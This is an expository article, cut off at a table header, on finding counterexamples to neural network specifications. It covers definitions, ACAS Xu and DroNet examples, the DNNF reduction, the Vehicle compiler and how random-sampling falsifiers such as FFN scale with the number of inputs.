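# Finding counterexamples to neural network specifications, and how the cost grows with the number of inputs

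## What a specification and a counterexample are

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights adjusted by a training procedure, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Developers mostly judge a network by its accuracy on a finite set of test inputs, but a network that takes real numbers as input could behave quite differently on the infinitely many others. In neural network verification, a field between machine learning and the mathematical checking of software, researchers therefore write a rule for a whole region of inputs. The rule is called a specification, and an input in the region whose output breaks the rule is a counterexample. Some programs only search for counterexamples, while others also try to prove that none exist. The amount of computation needed for either task depends on how many numbers the network takes as input, though it does not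 always increase with that number.

### Definitions

A network with n inputs and m outputs is a function f from ℝⁿ to ℝᵐ. It consists of layers of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant and applies an activation function. The most common activation function in this literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights stay fixed after training, so anyone with the network's file can evaluate f at a point, and each such evaluation is called a query.

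A specification joins a condition P on the inputs to a condition Q on the outputs. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, in *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*, call them the pre-condition and the post-condition. The network meets the specification when

for every x in ℝⁿ: if P(x), then Q(f(x)).

A counterexample is an input x for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false. An input that doesn't satisfy P is never a counterexample, however bad its output. In most published work P is a box, which sets a lower and an upper bound on each component of x. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (Das and Mohalik, 2021) defines P this way, and defines Q as comparisons between two outputs or between an output and a constant, combined with "and" and "or".

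The tools work with the negation of the specification. VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, uses a file format called VNN-LIB. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers read each file as the definition of a counterexample, P(x) and not Q(f(x)). If some x satisfies the file ("SAT"), the network breaks the specification; if none does ("UNSAT"), the specification holds. The format can only express questions about whether such an x exists, so, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out, whoever writes a "for all inputs" rule must first negate it by hand. Negation changes "and" to "or". For example, the rule "class 3 outscores every other class" becomes "class 1 scores at least as high as class 3, or class 2 does, or class 4 does", and so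 on for the remaining classes.

### A running example

Take a network with n inputs, each in [0, 1], and a single neuron:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = ReLU(x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 0.5)).

The specification is that the output is at most 0.3. For n = 2, the constant is 1.5, so the output is 0 at (0.5, 0.5), 0.1 at (0.8, 0.8), and 0.5 at (1, 1). The input (1, 1) is a counterexample because its output is more than 0.3.

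It has company. Write sᵢ = 1 − xᵢ for the amount by which input i falls short of 1. The inputs then add up to n minus the sum of the shortfalls, and the n cancels:

f(x) = ReLU(0.5 − (s₁ + … + sₙ)).

The output exceeds 0.3 exactly when the shortfalls sum to less than 0.2. For n = 2, the violating set is a right triangle in the corner of the unit square at (1, 1), with legs of length 0.2. The point (0.95, 0.9) lies inside it and gives an output of 0.35. The point (0.9, 0.9) lies on the slanted edge, where the output is 0.3 and the specification still holds. For n = 100, the shortfalls must still sum to less than 0.2, so their average must be below 0.002.

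This network's output never falls when an input rises, so the all-ones corner is the worst case and finding it takes no special software. That also makes the network a decent test case, because one can write down the whole violating set for every n and see how a given method handles it.

### Robustness, reachability, equivalence

The running example is a reachability specification, which requires inputs from a given region to produce outputs in a given region. Shriver and colleagues give a more serious case with DroNet, a network that steers a small autonomous quadrotor. It takes a greyscale image of 200 by 200 pixels and returns a steering angle and a probability of collision. Their specification requires the steering angle to stay within 5 degrees of straight ahead whenever the predicted probability of collision is at most 0.1. The specification is global because P admits every point of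 [0, 1]⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰, including images that look nothing like photographs.

A local robustness specification applies to a classifier at one particular input. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines a network as δ-locally robust at x if it assigns the same label to x and to every x′ that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate. A counterexample is an x′ within that range that gets a different label, which the machine-learning literature calls an adversarial example. Shriver and colleagues catalogued the benchmarks in use and found that most consisted mainly of local robustness specifications. Much of what the field has learned about the computation needed to find counterexamples therefore comes from small regions around known inputs.

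An equivalence specification compares two networks. Engineers often compress a trained network, for instance by quantisation (storing the weights with fewer digits), and want to know whether the smaller version still behaves like the original. The specification is that |f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in P, and a counterexample is an input in P for which the two outputs differ by ε or more. Until recently, the standard file format supported only one network, so people first merged the two into a single file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that nobody deploys the merged file, and their new version of the format lets one query declare several networks. The query's author can also mark two networks as having the same structure but different weights, so that a solver can reuse bounds derived for one on the other.

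Global robustness has no reference input and requires the outputs to stay close for every pair of nearby inputs. It can be checked with two copies of the network, one for each input in the pair. This doubles the number of neurons, and the search runs over 2n numbers instead of n. Katz and colleagues managed to prove global robustness only for small networks.

### ACAS Xu

Almost every study of the subject uses a family of networks developed for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Early in its development, the system relied on a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. This size raised concerns for certified avionics hardware, so researchers explored replacing the table with neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. The table describes each situation with seven variables. Five of them became the networks' inputs: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder),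 the angle θ at which it lies, its heading ψ, the speed v_own of one's own aircraft and the speed v_int of the intruder. The developers trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations of the other two variables, the previous advisory (five values) and the time until vertical separation is lost (nine values). Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total, and five outputs, which are scores for the advisories "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

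Katz and colleagues wrote ten specifications for these networks. The one they number φ₂ states that if the intruder is distant and much slower than one's own aircraft, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score. In symbols, with distance in feet and speed in feet per second:

if ρ ≥ 55947.691 and v_own ≥ 1145 and v_int ≤ 60, then score(clear) < max(score(weak left), score(weak right), score(strong left), score(strong right)).

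A counterexample is therefore an encounter at a distance of some 17 kilometres or more for which "clear of conflict" scores at least as high as all four turns. Katz and colleagues tested φ₂ on 36 of the networks. Their program found counterexamples for 35 and proved that the remaining one satisfies φ₂. They report that the behaviour later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may get another turn even with the intruder far away. The counterexample to φ₈, by contrast, exposed an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had also shown this fault, and the developers meant to remove it by retraining. Both cases meet the definition of a counterexample above, but people have to judge whether to fix the network or the specification.

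### Falsifiers, verifiers and the burden of proof

A falsifier searches for counterexamples and cannot prove that none exists. Das and Mohalik call theirs "sound but not complete". It is sound because any input it reports does break the specification, and incomplete because failing to find such an input does not show that the specification holds. A verifier tries to prove that the specification holds. For a verifier, soundness mainly means never reporting a proof when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it always ends with a proof or a counterexample. Reluplex, the verifier of Katz and colleagues, is both sound and complete as an abstract procedure, but they acknowledge that the program loses the guarantee of soundness because it uses floating-point arithmetic for speed. Other verifiers are incomplete by design. One of these, ERAN, found no violations in the experiments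 of Shriver and colleagues, because its algorithm focuses on proving that specifications hold.

Actual tools don't always fit these definitions neatly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes SobolBox, a falsifier that samples the input region and, if it finds no counterexample, may return "UNSAT" with a caution that the answer is high-confidence but unsound. The competition also included SoundnessBench, a set of problems in which every instance has a counterexample, some deliberately placed where standard gradient searches have trouble finding them, so a tool that reports a proof on one of these problems probably has a bug.

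The two possible answers also differ in how they can be checked. A claimed counterexample can be checked by running the network once on the input and seeing whether P holds and Q fails, regardless of how the input was found or how long the search took. This fact is also half of Katz and colleagues' argument that the problem is NP-complete. The claim that no counterexample exists covers infinitely many inputs, so no finite set of successful tests can prove it. Earlier certification work on ACAS Xu had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues consider that insufficient for networks, which are continuous and may behave incorrectly between the tested points.

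In the running example with n = 2, testing all 81 combinations of 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 gives a largest output of exactly 0.3 and finds no violation, although the triangle of counterexamples begins at the point that gives this output. A proof has to cover the whole region. The weaker specification "output at most 0.5" is easy to prove. No input exceeds 1, so at every point in the square the sum is at most n and the output is at most n − (n − 0.5) = 0.5.

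When two tools disagree in VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verification tools, the burden of proof falls on the one that claims a violation. The organisers run the network on the input that tool supplies and ignore the output it reports. They use ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.

A single query can show whether an input is a counterexample only up to rounding error. At (0.9, 0.9) the exact output of the example is 0.3, which is allowed. Double-precision arithmetic gives 0.30000000000000004, which is a violation, while single precision gives about 0.29999995, which is not. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues therefore fixed the version of ONNX Runtime and stopped allowing any tolerance on the input condition. Roy and colleagues address the same problem in the file format, where an author must now declare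 which kind of number the query is about and must explicitly permit a solver to treat the network as a function on the real numbers.

### What "more inputs" can mean

A study that reports how cost grows "with network size" may have varied the input dimension n, or the effective input dimension (the number of inputs that the specification allows to vary), or the number of neurons, or the width of the input region. These are separate quantities. Kaulen and colleagues list the effective input dimension of each competition benchmark next to its number of parameters, meaning weights and constants, and the two have little to do with each other:

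| Benchmark | What the networks do | Parameters | Effective input dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLLVerifyBench | randomly generated test functions | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 |
| cGAN | generate images of a road obstacle | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| ACAS Xu | aircraft advisories | 13,000 | 5 |
| safeNLP | classify sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| VGGNet16 | classify photographs | 138 million | up to about 150,000 |

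Specifications for the same network can have different effective input dimensions. Those for the VGGNet16 network range from letting a single pixel vary to letting all 150,528 input values vary. ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, but specification φ₄ sets the intruder's heading ψ to exactly 0, leaving four free.

The width of the input region affects solving time at least as much as the number of inputs does. At one input point of one ACAS Xu network, Katz and colleagues needed 6 seconds to prove local robustness for δ = 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for δ = 0.1. Width can also change the answer, because widening a region keeps every existing counterexample and may add new ones. At another point, they proved that no counterexample exists within 0.025 but found one within 0.05.

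Benchmarks usually differ in several of these ways at once. Shriver and colleagues report that TensorFuzz, a program that searches by random mutation, was the most successful falsifier on ACAS Xu but found no counterexamples on DAVE, a pair of networks for self-driving cars. They conjecture that the cause is DAVE's larger input space, which has 30,000 inputs against 5 for ACAS Xu. They may well be right, but the DAVE networks also have more neurons (10,277 and 82,669 against 300), a different architecture and different specifications, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of input size.

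In the running example, these quantities can vary separately. The network has one neuron whatever the value of n, each input ranges over an interval of width 1, and all n inputs vary, so only the input dimension grows. Fixing inputs lowers only the effective dimension. Holding 90 of 100 inputs at 1 makes their shortfalls zero and leaves exactly the ten-input problem. If just one of those 90 is held at 0.8 instead, its shortfall uses up the whole allowance of 0.2, so no counterexample is left.

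## Turning a specification into a quantity to minimise

With two inputs, the running example outputs 0 at (0.5, 0.5) and 0.1 at (0.8, 0.8). Both outputs meet the specification, which allows anything up to 0.3, so a program that records only "met" or "broken" gives both points the same result. The second output is closer to the limit, though, and a search could use that difference. Many falsifiers therefore compute a violation margin, a number that shrinks as the output approaches the forbidden range and is negative exactly when the specification is broken. The search then minimises this margin and can stop at the first negative value.

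### From logic to arithmetic

The margin for a comparison is the difference between its two sides. For "output at most 0.3", the margin is 0.3 − f(x), which is 0.3 at (0.5, 0.5), 0.2 at (0.8, 0.8), −0.05 at (0.95, 0.9) and −0.2 at (1, 1).

If a rule joins several conditions with "and", breaking one of them breaks the rule, so the margin of the whole is the minimum of the separate margins. If it joins them with "or", a counterexample has to break them all, and the margin is the maximum. Negating a condition flips the sign. The ACAS Xu specification φ₂, for example, requires "clear of conflict" to score below at least one of the four turns. That is four comparisons joined by "or", and the margin is

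max(score(weak left), score(weak right), score(strong left), score(strong right)) − score(clear).

If "clear of conflict" scores 10 and the highest-scoring turn 12, the margin is 2.

φ₂ requires a strictly lower score, so a tie violates it, but the margin at a tie is 0 rather than negative. Waga (2020), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking*, states the general guarantee that if the value is positive, the specification holds, and if the specification holds, the value is at least zero. When the value is zero, the specification may or may not hold. On a computer, one can resolve this ambiguity by moving the threshold to the next representable number.

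### Where the idea comes from

Engineers first used such margins to test control systems, like a car's automatic transmission, whose specifications concern signals that change over time. *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* (2020) traces the method to Fainekos and Pappas, who in 2006 gave formulas of temporal logic a numerical value in place of true or false. "Always" works like an "and" over every moment, so it becomes a minimum over time, and "eventually" becomes a maximum. If the rule is that a car stays below 120 km/h for 30 seconds, a drive that peaks at 80 has a margin of 40, and one that peaks at 115 has a margin of 5. An optimiser can then adjust the throttle and brake signals to reduce the margin, without any information about the car's internals.

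Taking maxima has a known weakness, which Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, call the scale problem. Their example is the rule that whenever the engine turns at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute, the speed must exceed 20 km/h. At each moment the margin is

max(4000 − rpm, speed − 20).

At 3,000 revolutions per minute the first term is 1,000, so slowing from 100 to 30 km/h leaves the margin unchanged, even though a counterexample needs low speed as well as high revolutions. Counting revolutions per hour instead turns the 4,000 into 240,000 and makes the problem worse. Zhang and colleagues say that replacing maximum and minimum with sums and products doesn't fix it. Their program never combines the two terms. It works on one condition at a time, choosing much as a gambler chooses among slot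 machines, and favours the condition whose margin has been falling fastest relative to its own past values.

Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*, compared the usual maximum and minimum with an additive alternative on a set of benchmark models. Neither was better overall, and the better choice depended on both the model and the specification. They also point out that two logically equivalent formulas can have different margins. For example, "if A then B, otherwise C" can be written as "(A and B) or (not A and C)" or as "(if A then B) and (if not A then C)". If A has a margin of 1 and B and C each have a margin of 5, the first formula has a margin of 1 and the second a margin of 5. Both formulas have the same counterexamples, but the engineer's choice between them changes the function the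 optimiser has to minimise.

### The DNNF reduction, worked through on DroNet

Programs that attack image classifiers are fast, but they accept only robustness specifications. Shriver and colleagues built a tool, DNNF, that rewrites other specifications into that form. It adds layers before and after the network so that existing attacks, such as projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts an input along the network's gradient, can run on the result without modification. Every rewritten problem has inputs in [0, 1]ⁿ, two outputs, and the specification that the first output always exceeds the second.

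Take their specification for DroNet, the quadrotor network with 40,000 pixels as inputs. Write s for the steering angle in degrees and p for the probability of collision:

for every x in [0, 1]⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰: if p ≤ 0.1, then −5 ≤ s ≤ 5.

DNNF first negates this, which gives a description of a counterexample. It then puts the description into disjunctive normal form, a list of alternatives joined by "or" in which each alternative is a set of conditions joined by "and":

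(p ≤ 0.1 and s < −5) or (p ≤ 0.1 and s > 5),

with the bounds on the pixels included in both alternatives. DNNF builds one robustness problem from each, so DroNet yields two.

Within an alternative, every condition becomes a linear inequality of the form "weighted sum ≤ constant". The condition s > 5 becomes −s < −5. DNNF then changes < to ≤ and lowers −5 to the next representable number, about −5.0000005 in single precision. The formulas below omit this shift. Each alternative contains 80,002 inequalities, two for each pixel and two for the outputs.

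The prefix is a single layer that enforces the 80,000 input constraints by computing xᵢ = lᵢ + (uᵢ − lᵢ)zᵢ, where lᵢ and uᵢ are the lower and upper bounds on input i and zᵢ runs from 0 to 1. DroNet's pixels already lie between 0 and 1, so the layer leaves them unchanged. In φ₂, where distances range from 55,947.691 to 60,760 feet, it would map z = 0.5 to about 58,354 feet. The layer needs one multiplication and one addition per input, so the computation it requires grows only in proportion to n.

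The suffix handles the other two inequalities. Its first layer has one ReLU neuron for each, which outputs the amount by which that inequality fails, or zero if it holds. Its second layer adds these amounts up to give the first output and sets the second output to a constant 0. The first outputs in the two DroNet problems are

g₋(x) = ReLU(s + 5) + ReLU(p − 0.1)

g₊(x) = ReLU(5 − s) + ReLU(p − 0.1)

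and the two robustness specifications are that g₋(x) > 0, and that g₊(x) > 0, for every x in [0, 1]⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰. A counterexample shows up as a tie, 0 against 0, so a falsifier has to count ties as violations. The check that Shriver and colleagues wrote for TensorFuzz does this.

The table gives the values for four invented pairs of DroNet outputs, with the margin max(p − 0.1, 5 − |s|) that the maximum and minimum rules produce.

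| Steering s | Collision probability p | Margin | g₋ | g₊ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 17.8 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 12 | 0 |

Only the last row is a counterexample, and only g₊ reaches zero there. The suffix needs its ReLUs because without them the sum for g₊ in the row above would be (5 − 12) + (0.9 − 0.1) = −6.2, and the very sharp turn would outweigh a collision probability far above the limit.

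DroNet's margin also has a scale problem, because it compares an angle in degrees with a probability. When the steering angle is within 4.1 degrees of straight ahead, 5 − |s| is larger than the maximum of p − 0.1, so the margin doesn't depend on p. The sums keep both terms, but they give one degree of steering as much weight as the entire range of p. If the specification used radians, 5 degrees would be 0.087 and the collision term would usually be the larger one.

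### Why the answer carries over

Shriver and colleagues prove that the original specification holds exactly when all the rewritten ones do. The suffix part of the proof uses the fact that ReLU outputs are never negative. Their sum is therefore zero only if each output is zero, which means every inequality in the alternative holds. The prefix part shows that every x within the bounds corresponds to some z in [0, 1]ⁿ, so no permitted input is lost.

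When an input region isn't a box, the prefix covers the smallest box around it, which includes points that the specification excludes. DNNF therefore also passes the inputs directly to the suffix, where extra neurons check the remaining input conditions.

If a falsifier finds a violating z for any one of the resulting problems, x = prefix(z) is a counterexample to the original specification. A verifier that proves all of them has proved the original specification, although it must also handle the added layers.

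### Limits of the reduction

The method requires linear inequalities. The algorithm fully covers 16 of the 17 published benchmarks that Shriver and colleagues examined. The exception is an adaptive cruise control specification that concerns behaviour over time. The program itself accepts only boxes and unions of boxes as input regions, and fully covers 13 of the benchmarks.

The algorithm covers some specifications only in principle. One group of specifications for the DAVE driving networks limits the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. Shriver and colleagues count it as supported because the region has flat faces, so linear inequalities can describe it. In two dimensions this region is a diamond with 4 sides, in three it is an octahedron with 8 faces, and in n dimensions it has 2ⁿ faces, each of which needs its own inequality. DAVE has 30,000 inputs, so there would be 2³⁰⁰⁰⁰ inequalities,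 far too many to write down or to build a suffix with a neuron for each.

Many rules that people care about have no formula in terms of pixels. *Attack logics, not outputs* (2025), a short position paper, proposes writing specifications over concepts that a person would recognise, such as "if the object is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign". Techniques from explainable AI would extract these concepts from the trained network. The paper sketches an argument that such specifications should leave a smaller space to search, but this is still a hypothesis. Any counterexample would also depend on how well the concepts had been extracted.

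The number of problems can also grow quickly, because disjunctive normal form multiplies out brackets. φ₂ needs a single problem with four suffix neurons, while a robustness specification for a classifier with ten classes needs nine problems, one for each wrong class. φ₈ says that either "weak left" or "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. A counterexample needs some other advisory to score no higher than "weak left" (four options) and some other advisory to score no higher than "clear of conflict" (four more), which makes 16 alternatives. Four of these are enough to cover every case, since either "weak right", "strong left" or "strong right" scores no higher than both, or the two tie. Mechanical expansion still produces all 16, and it turns k two-way choices joined by "and" into 2ᵏ alternatives. The number of problems doesn't depend on how many inputs the network has, unless the specification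 contains an "or" for each input.

The last difficulty is that once an inequality holds, its neuron outputs zero and has zero slope. If a search has brought p below 0.1, the neuron's output therefore stays at zero as p drifts back towards the limit, and changes only after p crosses it. Where all the inequalities of an alternative hold, the whole output is flat. In the running example, DNNF would produce ReLU(0.3 − f(x)), which is 0 at both (0.95, 0.9) and (1, 1), although the margins are −0.05 and −0.2. This hardly matters if any counterexample will do, since the search is over by then. Finding the worst violation would require the margin without the ReLU.

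The network itself can also be flat, which is a separate problem. With two inputs, the running example outputs 0 wherever the shortfalls add up to 0.5 or more, which is seven eighths of the square. Across that region, the margin and the DNNF output both stay at 0.3. As n grows, the region's share of the input cube approaches 1.

### Pushing a single output up or down

FFN, a falsifier by Das, Mohalik and colleagues, uses a simple rule to pick one output to maximise or minimise, rather than using margins. To break "output i ≤ output j", FFN maximises output i, though it could equally minimise output j. If one output appears on the same side of several comparisons, FFN maximises or minimises that output, whether "and" or "or" joins the comparisons. For φ₂ it maximises the score of "clear of conflict". For φ₃ and φ₄, which say that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score, it minimises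 the same score. FFN then samples inputs and narrows the search region around those with the best values.

When a specification compares one output with a constant, the rule and the margin are equivalent. Maximising f(x) in the running example is the same as minimising 0.3 − f(x), and φ₁, which limits the score of "clear of conflict" to 1500, works the same way. The rule and the margin can rank inputs differently when a specification compares outputs with each other. Suppose "clear of conflict" scores 10 and the highest-scoring turn scores 12 at one input, and the scores are 15 and 30 at another. FFN would rank the second input higher because 15 is more than 10. But the margin of φ₂ is 2 at the first input and 15 at the second, so by that measure the second is further from a counterexample.

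The rule also ignores parts of longer specifications. φ₇ requires that neither "strong right" nor "strong left" ever has the lowest score, but FFN uses only the "strong right" score. (The paper's text says FFN maximises this score, while its table says FFN minimises it. Minimising makes sense, because a counterexample needs "strong right" or "strong left" to have the lowest score.) For φ₈, FFN maximises the "clear of conflict" score and ignores "weak left".

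FFN tests every sampled input against the complete specification, so a poor objective can waste time but can't produce a false counterexample. It found real counterexamples for both φ₇ and φ₈. The rule also has the advantage of never combining two quantities, so a difference in scale can't make one mask the other.

### Writing specifications for thousands of inputs

An engineer must first write the specification in a form that the tools accept, and with thousands of inputs that calls for a compiler. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey describe the compiler for the Vehicle language in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*. In Vehicle, an engineer can state a rule in physical units and include the conversion to the network's own inputs in the specification.

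The main obstacle is that a VNN-LIB query may mention only the network's inputs and outputs. Suppose an engineer writes a rule about two quantities, a₀ and a₁, but the network receives x₀ = a₀ + a₁ and x₁ = a₀ − a₁. The compiler must solve for a₀ = (x₀ + x₁)/2 and a₁ = (x₀ − x₁)/2, then rewrite the rule in terms of x₀ and x₁. Solving n such equations by standard elimination can take on the order of n³ steps, or about 480 million for a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit.

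Vehicle usually avoids this by treating a whole array of inputs as one variable. If the specification implies that the network's input array equals the engineer's array, the compiler substitutes one for the other in a single step. It tries each row separately, and then each element, only if it finds no such equation.

Daggitt and colleagues measured compilation time on a laptop processor, averaging over ten runs and excluding type-checking and solving the resulting queries. All ten ACAS Xu specifications together compiled into 42 queries in 0.47 seconds. For a local robustness specification and a monotonicity specification (which compares two runs of the same network), compilation time grew linearly as the number of inputs rose from 100 to 6,000. No compiler could do better than linear here, because the number of conditions in the finished query is proportional to the number of inputs. When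 they made Vehicle always work element by element, compiling the robustness specification quickly became impractical even for fairly small networks.

Daggitt and colleagues describe the worst case as exponential in the number of dimensions of the input tensor. A tensor is an array of numbers, and its dimensions are its axes, so a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel has three dimensions but 3,072 inputs. In the worst case the compiler must solve separately for every part of the array, down to each row and each element, and each attempt may involve every element. A 10 by 10 array has 100 elements and 110 parts, which makes about 11,000 steps. A 10 by 10 by 10 array has 1,000 elements and 1,110 parts, which makes about 1.1 million. Each further axis of length 10 multiplies the work by roughly 100, which is why the bound is exponential in the number of axes. Each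 also multiplies the number of inputs, n, by 10, so the bound grows only a little faster than n². This is still far worse than linear growth, since a plain list of 6,000 inputs would take 36 million steps.

The analysis leaves out the growth that "or" can cause. Vehicle avoids some of this growth because a VNN-LIB query can itself contain "or", and the compiler splits a specification only where different alternatives give different solutions for the engineer's variables. Daggitt and colleagues argue that if the compiler does have to split exponentially many times, compilation time hardly matters, because solving all the resulting queries will take far longer. The compiler also looks for repeated uses of the same network on the same input and merges them, because each extra copy of the network can increase solving time exponentially.

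## Searching by sampling, and how the number of samples grows

The simplest falsifier draws inputs at random from the region that P allows, runs the network on each one and stops at the first counterexample. It does not use the violation margin. If counterexamples make up a share p of the region, each query succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Let E be the average number of queries. The search always makes one query, and with probability 1 − p it is then back where it started, so E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. The number of queries varies a lot between runs. When p is small, about 37% of runs have still found nothing after 1/p queries, and it takes about 3/p queries to bring that down to 5%.

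The number of inputs doesn't appear in this formula. It matters only through its effect on p.

### The running example

An input to the running example is a counterexample when its shortfalls s₁, …, sₙ add up to less than 0.2. Each shortfall must then be below 0.2 itself, so all the counterexamples lie in a small cube in the corner, with volume 0.2ⁿ. The condition on the sum keeps only 1/n! of that cube. To see why, replace the shortfalls with their running totals s₁, s₁ + s₂ and so on. This change of variables preserves volume, and it turns the counterexamples into lists of n numbers below 0.2 in increasing order. Increasing order is one of n! equally likely orders, so

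p = 0.2ⁿ / n!

and uniform sampling needs 5ⁿ · n! queries on average.

| Inputs n | Violating share p | Average queries | Time at a million queries a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 | 0.05 milliseconds |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 750 | 0.75 milliseconds |
| 5 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 375,000 | 0.4 seconds |
| 10 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3.5 × 10¹³ | 410 days |
| 20 | 4.3 × 10⁻³³ | 2.3 × 10³² | 7 × 10¹⁸ years |

The length of the search grows faster than exponentially with the number of inputs, because adding the nth input multiplies it by 5n. The second input makes the search 10 times as long, and the tenth makes it 50 times as long.

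These figures assume that the falsifier samples evenly over the whole cube. If it instead sets each input to 0 or 1 by coin toss, it hits the all-ones corner on average once in 2ⁿ queries, which is 32 queries for n = 5 and 1,024 for n = 10. The number of queries still grows exponentially, but it stays practical up to a much larger n. This works here because the worst input happens to be a corner.

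Some problems require this kind of sampling. The SAT ReLU benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe, consists of networks built from random logical formulas with 2 to 100 true-or-false variables. Each input can take any value from 0 to 1, but a second output rejects any point whose inputs aren't all exactly 0 or 1. The counterexamples are therefore isolated points with no volume, so uniform sampling has p = 0 even with two inputs. Rounding each sampled value to 0 or 1 makes a hit possible, but a formula with 100 variables and a single solution would still take about 10³⁰ tries.

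### When more inputs make no difference

Random sampling can find counterexamples quickly even in high dimension, though people often say it fails there. Take a network that adds up its n inputs, each in [0, 1], and a specification that the output is at most n/2. If an input x gives an output below n/2, its mirror image 1 − x gives one above n/2 and so violates the specification. Half the input cube therefore consists of counterexamples, and sampling needs two queries on average to find one, whether the network has two inputs or DroNet's 40,000.

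The violating set there and the one in the running example, where the inputs must add up to more than n − 0.2, are both half-spaces, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. They differ in where the boundary cuts the cube. The sum of n uniform inputs averages n/2, with a standard deviation of √(n/12). For n = 100 that is 50 and 2.9, so the running example's boundary at 99.8 lies 17 standard deviations above the average. If the boundary stays one standard deviation above the average as n grows, the violating share settles at about 16%. Even for a rule such as "the average input is at most 0.6", the boundary moves more standard deviations out as n grows, and the violating share falls from about 14% of the cube at n = 10 to about one point in 4,000 at n = 100.

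Inputs that don't affect the specification don't increase the number of queries uniform sampling needs. If we add 998 inputs that the network ignores to the two-input running example, p is still 0.02, so the search still takes 50 queries. TensorFuzz's failure on DAVE probably means p is tiny there.

### FFN: sample, keep the best, shrink the box

If p is small, a falsifier has to learn something from the inputs that didn't break the specification. FFN, the falsifier of Das and Mohalik, uses them to narrow the region it samples from. Once it has picked an output to maximise or minimise, it repeats these steps:

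1. Draw 30n inputs uniformly from the current box and test each against the full specification. If one breaks it, stop and report it.
2. Add the best input from earlier rounds, rank all of them by the chosen output, and label the top few positive and the rest negative.
3. Pick one positive input b and one coordinate i, both at random.
4. For each negative input, compare its coordinate i with that of b. If it is lower, raise the box's lower bound on coordinate i to a random value between the two. If it is higher, lower the upper bound in the same way.

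The rounds continue until every side of the box is shorter than 10⁻⁶. FFN then restarts with a new random seed, up to a limit of 60 seconds. The scheme adapts a general optimiser called RACOS, short for randomised coordinate shrinking, and needs only the network's outputs.

Suppose one round on the running example with n = 2 uses four samples instead of 60: (0.9, 0.7), (0.4, 0.8), (0.6, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.95). Only the first is positive, because it gives an output of 0.1 and the others give 0. If FFN picks the first coordinate, it might raise the lower bound to 0.7, since all three negative inputs lie below 0.9 in that coordinate. The new box, [0.7, 1] × [0, 1], still contains the whole triangle of counterexamples. The triangle now fills 6.7% of the box instead of 2%, so the expected number of further samples drops from 50 to 15.

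A cut can also go wrong. If one of the negative inputs had been (0.95, 0.2), FFN would have lowered the upper bound to somewhere between 0.9 and 0.95. A bound of 0.92 would remove nearly two thirds of the triangle. FFN uses restarts because nothing later in the same run can restore the lost part.

The procedure also needs samples with different outputs to guide its search. The running example outputs more than 0 only where the shortfalls sum to less than 0.5, which is a fraction 0.5ⁿ/n! of the input space. With five inputs, that is one point in 3,840, so a first batch of 150 samples has about a 4% chance of containing one. With ten inputs, it is one in 3.7 billion. If no sample lands in this region, all the samples tie at 0 and FFN shrinks the box towards an arbitrary point.

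Das and Mohalik ran FFN only on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, so their results don't directly show how the number of queries grows with n. The procedure itself gives some indication. FFN cuts one coordinate per round, so a run that has to narrow every input needs at least n rounds and therefore at least 30n² queries. That comes to 750 for ACAS Xu and 27 billion for DAVE, which has 30,000 inputs. Unlike uniform sampling, FFN also needs extra queries for inputs that don't affect the output. If only two inputs out of 1,000 affect the output, only one round in 500 cuts a useful coordinate.

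### FFN's results on ACAS Xu

Das and Mohalik tested all 45 networks against all ten specifications. These 450 problems took 4.5 hours on a laptop processor. They compared FFN with two verifiers, nnenum, which traces sets of possible values through the layers, and Neurify, which bounds the outputs with symbolic intervals. For φ₂, nnenum reported that 43 of the 45 networks have counterexamples, and FFN found one for each of the 43. FFN and nnenum both reported three violating networks for φ₃ and three for φ₄.

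They then ran FFN 100 times on each problem and published figures for the problems where it succeeded in more than 90 runs. The table shows some of these figures, with times in seconds. In a label such as 1_6, the first number stands for the previous advisory and the second for the time until vertical separation is lost.

| Specification | Network | FFN samples | FFN time | nnenum time | Neurify time |
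|---|---|---|---|---|---|
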